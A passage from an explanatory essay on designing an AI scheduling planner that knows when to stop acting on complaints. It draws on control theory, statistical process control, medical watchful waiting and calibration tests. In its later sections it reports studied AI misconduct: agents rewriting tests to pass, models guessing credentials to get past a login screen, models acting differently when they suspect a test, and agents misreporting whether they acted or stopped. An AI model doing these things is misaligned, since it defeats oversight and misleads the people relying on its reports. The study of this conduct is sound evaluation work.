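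One way to stop effort from growing forever is to cap it, which works if the developer knows roughly where the limit lies. Another is to add a leak, which removes a fixed share of the accumulated effort each week. With a 50% leak, effort levels off at 5.5 units. But a leak also weakens remedies that work. If grouping meetings had no limit, the leaky controller would settle at a complaint rate of 8.5% instead of 5%.

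The third cure is to stop adding to the total once extra effort has no effect. MathWorks' *Anti-Windup Control Using a PID Controller* describes a related method, back-calculation, which reduces the total while the controller is at its limit. An engineer usually knows a valve's limit in advance, but the planner has to find its own. In the second week it raises effort by 2.75 units, which should lower the complaint rate by 2.75 points, but the rate doesn't change. Since chance shifts the weekly rate by only about 0.3 points, the planner has good reason to stop, unless the remedy needs longer to work.

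None of the available remedies can reduce complaints to 5%, so the developer should change that target. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 10B* describes a similar constraint in motors and steering, where anti-windup prevents overshoot but does not change the physical limit.

### Models that find it hard to do nothing

A language model can escalate its actions indefinitely without a formula like this. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep two quantities near a target of 100 for 100 steps. The models could add to a quantity but not subtract from it, so after an overshoot they had to wait for random changes to bring it down. They often managed this for a while, then began adding without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini finished 10,978 units above the target, although it saw a penalty for the excess at each step. When they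 had only one quantity to manage, both models could usually wait.

Later models still have trouble holding back. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a contradictory instruction, that made it wrong to go ahead with one of them. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks that called for action but held back correctly in only 59% of the others. Being good at the tasks did not make a model better at holding back. Even the best model got both tasks right in fewer than 60% of pairs.

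Programming agents similarly often change code that needs no fix. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of faults that had already been fixed. The agents changed the working code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the fault first made it less likely to leave the code alone. Asking it to reproduce the fault and then either fix it or abstain raised the share of cases in which it correctly left the code alone from 60.5% to 88.5%, apparently because the prompt made clear that doing nothing could count as success.

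The same instruction made results worse when the earlier repair was incomplete. Every case then needed an edit, but the agent edited the code in only 6% of them, down from about 23%. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, found a similar reversal with GPT-4o as a student adviser. The model recommended action for 73% of students, although 70% needed none according to a rule applied with hindsight. A prompt against over-intervention made it intervene too little. The percentages call for some caution because Atkinson wrote the rule himself and was promoting an alternative system.

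Telling the planner to be more careful may therefore only replace needless interventions with neglected complaints. The planner should check whether anything unusual has happened before it reacts to a bad week.

### Ordinary weeks and unusual ones

In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs distinguished two sources of variation in a process. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present and produce ordinary ups and downs. A special cause is something out of the ordinary, such as a failed software update that deletes half the planner's bookings. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes two mistakes: reacting to ordinary variation as if it had a special cause, which is called tampering, and dismissing a special cause as ordinary variation.

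W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who popularised Shewhart's ideas, demonstrated tampering by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target. The marbles scatter even when the funnel stays fixed above the target. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes his four rules for aiming. The first is to leave the funnel alone, and the second is to move it after every drop by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction.

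The second rule sounds sensible but doubles the variance. Call the random scatter of one drop e₁ and of the next e₂. After the first drop, the funnel moves to −e₁, so the second marble lands at

e₂ − e₁.

The two scatters are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ², where σ² is the variance with the funnel fixed. The same holds for every later drop. Correcting only half of each error, as the planner's controller does, still raises the variance by a third. A planner that rewrites its scheduling rules after every slightly bad week would make its users' weeks less predictable without making them better on average.

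A control chart helps to avoid this. It plots the complaint rate each week between two limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. For 10,000 people and a normal rate of 12%, they are

12% ± 3 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000),

or about 11% to 13%. A week at 12.7% calls for no special response. A week at 14% does, and so might eight weeks in a row above 12%. By chance alone, a stable rate would cross the limits only about once in seven years of weekly surveys. Reports of danger or unfair treatment need attention whatever the chart looks like.

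The formula assumes 10,000 separate people who answer independently. If the developer counts messages, repeat complainers make the true limits wider. When 1,200 people send one complaint each, the weekly total will normally vary by about 104 either way, but when 400 people send three each, it will vary by about 180. The limits for an office are also too narrow if the developer counts the same 2,500 people over four weeks as 10,000 different people. Counting each person once a week, as the planner's survey does, avoids both problems. People who complain nearly every week then make the rate slightly steadier.

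Teammates can still have a bad week together. If teams have ten people and the correlation between teammates is a modest 0.05, as assumed earlier, the limits widen to about 10.8% and 13.2%. It is safer to calculate the limits from the actual spread over twenty or thirty ordinary weeks.

Macgregor (1990) argues in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that the funnel is a poor model of many real processes. Chemical plants have adjusted their processes continuously for decades with excellent results. This works because a temperature that has drifted will probably still be off a minute later, whereas one marble's miss doesn't help predict the next. If complaints rise gradually because the company takes on more work every month, the planner should adjust to that trend and not wait for a week when complaints jump.

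A rate inside the limits can also be far too high. If the half-hour default meeting breaks up everyone's afternoons, it is a common cause, so no single week will stand out. Deming held managers responsible for common causes, and *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* gives his estimate that 94% of problems fall to management. That figure is a rule of thumb, but it gives the developer a reason to test a redesign of the default instead of reacting to individual weeks.

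### When a remedy is worth its cost

For an individual complaint, the planner can use a simple rule. It should act when

p × V > C,

where p is the probability that the remedy brings lasting relief, V is the value of that relief and C is the cost of trying. The cost includes the interruption, the loss of privacy and the loss of control over one's own calendar. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces this kind of reasoning to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who weighed automatic action against the cost of interrupting someone, the value of asking and the option of waiting.

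Suppose grouping the accountant's scattered meetings has a 30% chance of bringing lasting relief, which she would value at ten hours of her time over a year, and the disruption would be as bad for her as losing an hour and a half. The expected benefit is three hours, so the planner should offer to group them. Reading her private messages might raise the chance to 35%, but she would rather lose eight hours than allow it. The planner should compare this option with grouping the meetings without reading her messages, not with doing nothing. The added expected benefit is only half an hour, far less than the eight hours she would give up to keep her messages private.

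Some limits should apply regardless of the expected benefit. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, treat permission as a hard constraint of this kind. An agent may predict that someone would agree, but only verified consent gives it permission. Without this constraint, a planner that overestimates its own usefulness could justify reading anything.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a similar rule into an assistant that offers help unasked. It speaks up only if the probability that the user will accept is at least

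C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN),

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of missing someone who needed help, and p_need the probability that help is needed. If a miss is four times as costly as a false alarm and the need is certain, a 20% chance of acceptance is enough. If the need is only 25% likely, the threshold rises to 50%. In tests on recorded activity, about 23% of the offers from their model were false alarms, compared with 52% for GPT-4o.

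The formula depends on good estimates, and a fixed 50% threshold worked better when the estimates of need were poorly calibrated. The developer should also replace acceptance in the planner with the probability of lasting relief, since people can readily follow advice and be no happier weeks later. That probability should be estimated from a trial where possible.

Designers can easily underestimate how disruptive an interruption is, because the help itself may be good. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players of a game disliked an AI helper's unsolicited advice, although several of them valued the explanations they had asked for. One complained of getting feedback on every change before finishing it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes an interruption budget, which limits the number of optional questions per session and adds a penalty for questions that take more effort to answer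 or that the agent could have avoided. People differ in how much they value their attention, so the planner could let each user choose the budget.

### A stopping point fixed in advance

Repeated failure should make the planner less likely to try again, which is the opposite of how the controller responds. Suppose the accountant's complaint has a 40% chance of being fixable and, if it is, each remedy the planner could try has an independent 50% chance of working. Lasting relief is still worth ten hours to her, and each attempt takes one.

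| Remedies that have failed | Chance the complaint is fixable | Chance the next remedy works | Expected benefit (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 14% | 7% | 0.7 |

After two failures, the third attempt would take more effort than its likely benefit justifies, so the planner should stop. A remedy aimed at a different cause might deserve a higher estimate, but that estimate should be based on more than her continued complaints.

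The developer should write down the stopping point before the first attempt, because after a failure there is nearly always a plausible argument for one more try. For the accountant, the planner could group her meetings for eight weeks, then ask whether she has usable blocks of free time and whether she wants her old calendar back. If the change hasn't helped, the planner restores the old calendar and offers one other remedy. Eight weeks won't reveal the lasting effect on one person, so the planner must take that estimate from a trial on many people. The accountant can end the experiment at any time without giving a reason.

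A system should take reversible steps first. Seven of the models that Liu and colleagues tested cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A planner could make the same mistake by giving up a meeting room before it has found another. It should secure the new arrangement and keep a copy of the old one before making the change.

An AI system also has to tell people when it stops. In about 18% of the runs where the models should have held back, they avoided the harmful action but never explained that they had stopped. A user could wait weeks for help that wasn't coming. In another 2.6% of runs, the model took the action and then reported that it hadn't.

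Some complaints should go to a person before the planner reaches its stopping point. If the remedy requires authority over staffing or deadlines, a manager has to decide. If the accountant's messages suggest that she is becoming ill, the planner should refer her to a person rather than try another calendar experiment. The person who takes over needs to know what the planner has tried and how it turned out, but the planner should get the accountant's consent before sharing anything private.

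### Watchful waiting

Doctors often see patients whose complaints will probably pass and for whom tests may cause trouble. *The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions* (van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial of 498 Dutch patients with unexplained complaints such as tiredness or itching. The researchers randomly assigned practices either to order blood tests immediately or to wait four weeks. Doctors told to test immediately tested 92% of their patients at the first visit, and those told to wait tested about 15%. Only six patients in the waiting groups had tests when they returned about four weeks later.

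That is encouraging, but few patients came back, and the trial did not show that the rest had recovered. Some may have given up, just as some of the planner's users stop answering the survey. The doctors also left out of the trial any patient whose complaint alarmed them.

Acting on a weak signal can lead to unnecessary follow-up. In British general practice, 1,000 blood tests for inflammation would produce about 236 false positives, according to *Added value and cascade effects of inflammatory marker tests*. Those would lead to some 710 extra doctor's appointments and 24 referrals over six months. A planner that investigates every minor complaint about meetings may similarly create more meetings.

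Waiting can include regular checks on the person. In active surveillance for prostate cancer, doctors test patients regularly and treat them if the disease progresses. *The Lancet Commission on prostate cancer* describes a trial in which men under surveillance had survival rates after 10 and 15 years equivalent to those of men who had immediate surgery or radiotherapy. By the fifteenth year, 75% of the men under surveillance had received some further treatment, so for many of them surveillance postponed treatment rather than replacing it.

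Watchful waiting for prostate cancer usually involves less monitoring, and doctors treat symptoms when they appear. Ventimiglia, Gedeborg and colleagues (2024), in *Natural History of Nonmetastatic Prostate Cancer Managed With Watchful Waiting*, found that the cancer was unlikely to progress or cause death in men whose life expectancy was under ten years. But *Who, When, and How* reports that doctors often add scheduled check-ups because symptoms can appear suddenly. For neuroendocrine tumours that have spread, *Clinical Management of Neuroendocrine Neoplasms in Clinical Practice* reports that experts advised against using waiting to avoid treatment altogether, because even the mildest of these tumours tend to grow.

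Waiting makes sense for the teacher in exam season, because her workload should fall in a few weeks and a delay does little harm. The planner can tell her that it will leave her calendar alone and ask again on a set date after the exams, or sooner if she wants. Waiting is riskier for a worker whose unpaid overtime grows every month, because the harm increases with delay, as it does for the patient with a growing tumour.

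Patients also disagree about whether to wait, for reasons no test can settle. *Factors influencing the decision to accept or decline aortic valve replacement* cites a study of people with oesophageal cancer in which some preferred monitoring so they could "enjoy life now", while others wanted to act immediately. The planner's users may differ in the same way, so it should offer waiting as an option.

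### When no remedy works

If the accountant still has no time after the planner has tried everything it reasonably can, the planner should let her say so without producing another plan. She may want to complain to a person or system that already knows about the Thursday report.

An honest explanation should be specific. If she has 22 hours of meetings and 20 hours of other work in a 40-hour week, no arrangement will fit them in, and the planner should show her the sum instead of promising to keep optimising. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) recommends that when a request is impossible, an agent should propose the least disruptive permitted change that would make it possible. Dropping one two-hour meeting would make the week fit, though it would leave no slack. The planner can offer to draft a message to her manager, and she decides whether to send it.

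When the planner can't fix a problem, it shouldn't imply that nobody can, because that could mislead someone deciding whether to confront her manager or look for another job. It also shouldn't tell her that people always find something to complain about, since that doesn't explain anything about her 42 hours of work.

She can then choose to keep the current calendar, go back to the old one, stop using the planner or ask it to stop raising the subject. If she keeps complaining, the planner should still record her complaints, even though it no longer responds with new interventions. Deleting them would make the fault harder to find if it turned out to be fixable.

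The planner should also record what it tried and why it stopped. If her employer later lets it decline meetings, or the developer finds a way to shorten them, the planner can search those records for people who might benefit and make each of them one offer. A review every six months or so would catch cases that nobody remembered to reopen.

### Changing expectations or the set point

If the planner can't improve someone's week, it might try to change her expectations. Sometimes this only means being honest. A new user who believes that software will free up ten hours a week should hear that two is more typical, if it is. She may be less disappointed, and she can also decide that two hours isn't worth the trouble.

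Persuading her to be content with less is harder to justify. The planner has a conflict of interest, and her later approval might only show that the persuasion worked. A reasonable rule is to let the planner give her accurate information and, if she asks, help her change her outlook, as a therapist would. The planner shouldn't earn any reward for the resulting drop in complaints.

The British philosopher David Pearce would go much further. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, he argues that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering and raise people's set points. He thinks better circumstances can't do this by themselves because people adapt to them. He wants people to still feel better or worse as things go well or badly, but within a much higher range.

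If someone's mood now varies between −5 and 5, adding 6 would make it vary between 1 and 11. She would still prefer a good week to a bad one by the same margin, just as subtracting a constant from the sales manager's ratings leaves his preference between two plans unchanged. She could go on noticing faults and wanting them fixed, and she might complain as often as before, so a lower complaint rate would be the wrong way to judge whether the change had worked.

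Pearce's premise about adaptation is too strong, given that unemployment and some disabilities seem to reduce people's wellbeing for years. But his proposal doesn't depend on circumstances having no effect. If some people are miserable in good conditions and others are cheerful in bad ones, a person's baseline matters too, and relieving chronic misery would be a very large benefit. Nobody yet knows whether anyone could raise that baseline safely, without also dulling people's response to danger.

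One objection is about consent. Someone can't fully know what a different baseline would be like, and once she has it, the change itself may make her approve of it. Parents who chose a child's baseline genetically would be deciding for someone who couldn't agree. Pearce replies to the point about children that nobody consents to their genes now, so leaving them to chance doesn't respect consent either. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks chance is neutral, but it doesn't give a scheduling program, or the employer who pays for it, any right to alter the moods of 10,000 adults who can consent or refuse for themselves.

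Another objection is that the resulting happiness would be inauthentic. Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience a person wants suggests that many people want to live a certain life, not just feel as though they do. Pearce can answer that a person with a higher baseline would still live her own life and respond to real events. Some people who recover from depression with medication say they feel more like themselves, which also counts against the idea that every chemical change makes a person less authentic. The objection is stronger when the change makes someone feel fine about a situation she has good reason to leave.

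An adult who wants to raise her own baseline could reasonably ask an AI to explain the options and their risks, and to help her find a doctor. But the planner shouldn't treat the difficulty of fixing her complaint as a reason to start that conversation.

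## Testing whether the AI judges fixability well

The planner's rule for acting on a complaint depends on accurate estimates of the chance of lasting relief. A developer can check these estimates much as weather services check rain forecasts. The tests described here combine existing methods from forecasting, statistics and AI evaluation, but applying them together to complaints is an untested proposal.

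### Cases with known answers

In a test environment, the developer can simulate the same spring for an invented worker twice, once with a remedy and once without, so each case has a definite answer about whether the remedy helped.

The simplest case has a planted fault, such as the half-hour default meeting that breaks up every free afternoon. The developer checks that the simulated worker complains while the fault is there and stops complaining for good once it is removed. In another case, the worker has 42 hours of commitments in a 40-hour week and the planner may not cancel or shorten anything, so no remedy is available.

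The developer should also include sham repairs, which look like fixes but leave the fault in place. For example, the calendar might get new colours and a notice that the scheduling problem is solved, while the half-hour meetings stay where they were. This tests whether the planner checks the calendar or just relies on the notice.

Programming agents do badly on a similar test. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents 150 software faults, each with an incorrect repair from a weaker model already applied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 8.7% of them, compared with 27.3% of the same faults without the incorrect repairs. For GPT-5.4 mini the figures were 5.3% and 24.4%. A bad repair may make a fault harder to fix as well as harder to notice, but the agents often left the code unchanged. Sonnet edited it in only 29% of cases.

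Testers can't easily be sure that a case has no remedy, because the AI may find one they overlooked. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, had three models complete tasks using a fixed set of tools, noted which tools every successful run had used, and took those tools away. Two people then checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible, while the rest could be done with another tool. A tester should therefore look at what the planner did before marking it wrong for trying. The method also requires a complete list of tools, which the developer won't have if the planner can search the web or write to a manager.

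Models sometimes answered these impossible tasks correctly anyway. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 such answers and found that in 91 the model had stated the result without using the required tools, possibly because it had seen the public test data in training. The planner's test cases should therefore be new, and the environment should contain no trace of the answers. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants clues that agents can use to cheat, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed fewer of the clues than GPT-6 Astra and other newer models, and acted on fewer of those they noticed.

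Each unfixable case should have a fixable counterpart that differs in one detail, such as whether the employer lets the planner decline meetings. Liu and colleagues built their tasks this way and gave credit only when a model got both tasks in a pair right. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses without reading the task can't expect more than 25%.

### Scoring the probabilities

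Before the planner acts, the tester asks it to estimate the probability that its chosen remedy will bring lasting relief that wouldn't have come without it. If the tester asked afterwards, the planner could adjust its answer to fit what happened.

Suppose the planner gives 80% to 100 complaints, of which 60 prove fixable, and 20% to another 100, of which 20 do. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities,

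Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to complaint i, and oᵢ is 1 if the complaint proved fixable and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the first group, the 60 fixable complaints each contribute 0.2² and the other 40 contribute 0.8², which averages 0.28. The second group averages 0.16, so the overall score is 0.22. The table compares this with two other ways the planner could have answered.

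| Probabilities given | First 100 complaints | Other 100 complaints | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 60% and 20% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 40% for everything | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The planner's 20% was accurate, but its 80% should have been 60%. Correcting this makes it perfectly calibrated and improves the score to 0.20. The bottom row, which gives every complaint 40%, is also perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the 200 complaints were fixable. But a planner that did this wouldn't help anyone decide which complaints to act on. It would lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to fixable complaints than to unfixable ones.

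The Brier score combines both qualities. For groups like these it equals

calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b),

where b is the overall share of fixable complaints. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that proved fixable, and discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's fixable share and b. The planner's original answers give 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Saying 60% removes the 0.02. Saying 40% for everything removes the 0.04 as well, which makes the score worse.

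Another way to measure discrimination is to pick one fixable and one unfixable complaint at random, many times, and count how often the fixable one got the higher probability, with ties counting as half. The planner scores 71%, while random guessing would score 50%. Relabelling every 80% as 60% leaves the 71% unchanged. A developer who knows the outcomes can therefore correct poor calibration fairly easily, but improving discrimination requires better information, such as the accountant's answer when asked which hour she would most like back.

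A small sample of complaints may not be enough to show that the planner's estimate of 80% is wrong. If 60 of 100 complaints prove fixable, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 50% to 70%, so 80% is clearly too high. If 6 of 10 do, it runs from roughly 30% to 90%, and the planner might be right.

Good calibration on built cases also may not carry over to real complaints, because the tester decides how many of the built cases are fixable. The share of unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*, which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, is similarly artificial. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tested a model on 8,220 of the benchmark's prompts, 44.7% of which were unanswerable. If half of the planner's test cases are fixable but only a tenth of its users' complaints are, it could pass the test and still greatly overestimate how many of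 those complaints are fixable.

The developer therefore has to check calibration on real complaints, where it can estimate what share of a group was fixable but can't tell which individual complaints were. Suppose the planner gives each of 200 complaints an 80% chance of being fixed by its remedy, and the remedy is applied to a random half. Three months later, 75% of the treated people have stopped complaining, as have 35% of the others. If the remedy made nobody worse off, it brought lasting relief to about 40% of the treated group, half the share the planner predicted.

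### The complaints nobody acts on

Ordinary records can't provide this check for complaints the planner dismisses. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court, so a program trained on past cases learns only from the people judges released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that it also affects a program that sets its own cutoff and gets outcomes only for cases scoring above it.

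Suppose the planner acts only on complaints it rates at least 50% likely to be fixable. In the example above, it would act on the first 100 complaints and dismiss the rest. If 50 of the dismissed complaints were fixable instead of 20, the planner's record of successes and failures would be the same. Training could then make things worse, because the dismissed complaints would continue and a developer might record them as more examples of people who can't be satisfied.

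A common way to correct a biased sample is to give extra weight to the kinds of cases it underrepresents. This doesn't work when only cases above a strict cutoff are treated, because there are no treated cases below the cutoff to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew.

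*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using experts' judgement in place of missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. It tested the method in simulations modelled on hotlines for reporting child maltreatment, where outcomes are known only for the reports that staff decide to investigate. The method beat the alternatives except in its known failure case. It seems risky for the planner, because managers who have always dismissed a complaint may all agree and be wrong.

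The more dependable cure is to investigate a random sample of the dismissed complaints. Suppose the planner dismisses 800 complaints a week, and the developer samples 5% of them. After thirteen weeks, a reviewer has examined 520 of the 10,400 dismissed complaints and found a workable remedy for 104, or 20%. Each sampled complaint represents twenty, so about 2,080 of the dismissed complaints probably had one. The margin of error on the 20% is about 3.4 percentage points. The reviewer shouldn't see the planner's estimates and should get some accepted complaints mixed in, since a reviewer who knows that the planner dismissed every complaint in the pile may dismiss them too.

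A review shows that a remedy looks workable, but the developer has to try it to learn whether the relief lasts. The developer can give the remedy to half of the 520 people and compare them with the rest, though the margin of error grows to as much as nine percentage points.

Random treatment has ethical limits. Offering an optional remedy to someone whose complaint the planner dismissed is fairly easy to justify, even if it wastes a little of her time. Withholding a promising remedy is harder, so a developer who needs an untreated group should use a waiting list. People should know that the planner runs such checks. Reports of danger or unfair treatment are also exempt from random assignment, and chance should never decide whose private messages the planner reads. At a child-protection hotline, investigating a random sample of dismissed reports would intrude on innocent families, and ignoring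 a random sample of serious ones could leave a child in danger.

### Thirty rounds of the same complaint

A planner that estimates probabilities well may still not act on them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, register internally that a question has no answer but often fail to say so. In some of the tasks Liu and colleagues tested, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had begun work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen the reason and carried on. Gloaguen and colleagues also saw agents confirm that a fault was already fixed and then change the code anyway.

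A behavioural test could use a simulated worker who writes "I have no time" in each of thirty rounds, with each round representing a week. In the first twenty rounds, nothing the planner is allowed to do would help. Testers would record three features of the planner's response.

| Feature | Mild response | Escalated response |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Offers to move one meeting | Rearranges the whole week |
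| Frequency | Asks again after a month | Checks in twice a day |
| Intrusiveness | Uses only the calendar | Asks to read private messages |

Some increase in the early rounds is reasonable, because the planner has a remedy or two to try. After that, none of the three should rise unless the facts change. In some runs, the testers can make the worker angrier without giving her anything new to report. The planner might reasonably reply more gently, but it has no more reason than before to move her meetings.

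In round 21, her employer starts letting the planner decline meetings. She doesn't know this and sends the same message as before. A good planner notices the new permission and makes her one offer. A planner that has learned to ignore her will also seem restrained for the first twenty rounds but will miss the remedy, so the planner should pass only if it shows restraint in those rounds and makes the offer in round 21. In half of the runs, nothing should change in round 21. Otherwise, the planner could learn to act in that round whether or not it has a new permission.

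Repeated failure made models cheat more often on impossible programming tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic checks on programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could then pass only by cheating, for example by rewriting the checks. On tasks from real software projects, models cheated in 33% of cases on average when they had one attempt, and in 38% when they could try repeatedly and see which checks had failed.

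GPT-5 cheated in 54% of these cases, although it had been instructed to stop and explain if the checks were wrong. When Zhong and colleagues gave it a command for ending the task and calling for a human, the rate fell to 9%. The command reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The planner's testers should therefore run the thirty rounds with and without an obvious way to hand the complaint to a person.

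These models are more than a year old, but newer ones still have trouble stopping when they are blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes computer tasks that began at a login screen, with no password supplied. Every production Claude model tried to guess or find credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded this behaviour. A planner rewarded whenever a complaint stops could similarly learn to get around anything that keeps it from stopping the complaint.

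### What simulated users can't show

The developer's instructions determine what relieves the simulated worker and whether she gets used to her free afternoons, so the test can't show how quickly real people adapt. She also doesn't feel pestered, so testers can count check-ins but need real people to tell them how many are too many. They also need trials with people to find out whether relief lasts.

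An AI that suspects a test may also behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can simply adjust the results for it. A planner that recognises the simulated worker might be patient with her during the test but still pester real people.

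Anthropic lists realism, very long interactions and impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its simulated audits. A thirty-round test of an unfixable complaint involves all three. To make some audits more realistic, Anthropic starts them from real internal sessions. It does this sparingly because the results can depend too much on one situation. The planner's developer could likewise start some tests from the complaint histories of users who agree. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5.2 has a separate section on impossible tasks, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

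### What scores on impossible tasks can tell a developer

Several public benchmarks measure whether models recognise when they can't do what they're asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight, which the user hasn't mentioned. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra reasoning training declined to answer 24% less often on average than the versions without it.

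More recent tests use newer models and different kinds of impossible tasks. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and could decline to choose. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one and checked whether the models declined more often.

| Test | What makes the task impossible | Among the newest models tested | Result |
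|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Missing, false or outdated information | GPT-4o, o1 | No model did well on all the datasets |
| Zhong and colleagues | Checks that contradict the instructions | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Cheated in 54% and 50% of cases |
| Cheng and colleagues | A missing tool | GPT-5.5 | Carried on in 23.5% of cases |
| Liu and colleagues | One changed detail, such as a failed tool | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | Got both halves right in 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs |
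| *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* | No right answer among the choices | Claude Fable 5.1, ChatGPT Astra | Declined 10.8 and 11.1 points more often than when the answer was there |
| Anthropic | A login screen and no password | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Tried to get in every time |

The Arctic results show that a cautious model may still judge badly. ChatGPT Astra declined to answer 63% of the questions when the right answer was present and about 74% when it wasn't. It scores about 56% at telling the two cases apart, where a coin toss would score 50%. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined when the right answer was present. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised the rate of declining by only about five percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for two of them. The rise may be small partly because a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice that it's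 missing.

Two models can also earn the same score by making opposite errors. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and correctly held back in 65.4% of the others. Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%. As planners, Gemini would probably act more often when it shouldn't, and Opus would more often fail to act when it should, though these tasks didn't test how the models handle complaints.

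More reasoning does not reliably make models decline or stop when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models instructions for robots that they should have declined, and GPT-5.4 declined less often at higher reasoning effort. Gloaguen and colleagues found that more reasoning had no significant effect on needless code changes. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning helped two medium-sized models stop but made a larger one slightly worse at it. Having one model plan the work and another carry it out helped more. The best such pair carried on in only 2.6% of the impossible tasks, perhaps because the planning model had to list the tools it needed before work began. A pair that stopped at every task would score 0%, so the developer would also need to check how many feasible tasks the pair refused.

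It is unclear how well these scores predict a model's judgment of human dissatisfaction. In most of the benchmarks, the model can find the obstacle by reading the question or looking at its tools. A worker's complaint that "I have no time" doesn't include that information, and whether anyone can fix it depends on her habits, her employer's rules and how she feels three months later. The tests most like this complaint are those with missing tools, which resemble a planner without permission to decline meetings, and those with reports of faults that somebody had already repaired. A model that overlooks a missing tool will probably overlook subtler obstacles too, so a poor score on these tests is a reason for concern, but a good score shows only that the model can recognise obstacles it has enough information to find.

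### Groups whose complaints went unanswered

An average score can hide that the planner judges one group's complaints much less accurately than another's. Suppose it has received 500 complaints from day staff and 500 from night staff. It tried a remedy for every day-shift complaint, and 200 of the remedies, or 40%, brought lasting relief. The employer always treated night shifts as unchangeable, so the planner tried remedies for only 25 night-shift complaints, and 10 worked. If the developer counts every complaint that continued as unfixable, the night staff's fixable share is 10 out of 500, or 2%. Among the 25 complaints for which the planner tried a remedy, it is 40%, the same as for the day staff.

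The 40% isn't reliable either, because 25 is a small number and the planner may have picked the easiest cases. With no assumptions about the other 475 complaints, the fixable share could be anywhere from 2% to 97%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing a program's accuracy and fairness across groups. When outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions, the data may support only a range. A single figure requires that every kind of case had some chance of selection and that selection didn't depend on anything missing from the records. Random sampling of dismissed complaints meets both conditions.

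*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) warns that selective labels are hardest to handle when the earlier selection was biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that models trained on such labels may be prone to systemic discrimination. A planner trained on the 2% would dismiss more of the night staff's complaints, and its records would then contain even fewer cases of a remedy working for them.

The developer should compare groups on the share of fixable complaints the planner dismisses and the share of unfixable ones it acts on. These shares can differ between groups even if the planner is well calibrated. Suppose it rates every complaint as either 20% or 60% likely to be fixable, these estimates are accurate in both groups, and it acts only on complaints rated 60%. If one group has a higher proportion of complaints rated 20%, the planner will dismiss a larger share of that group's fixable complaints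 and act on a smaller share of its unfixable ones.

| | Complaints given 60% | Complaints given 20% | Fixable in total | Fixable but dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day staff | 150 | 50 | 100 | 10 (10%) |
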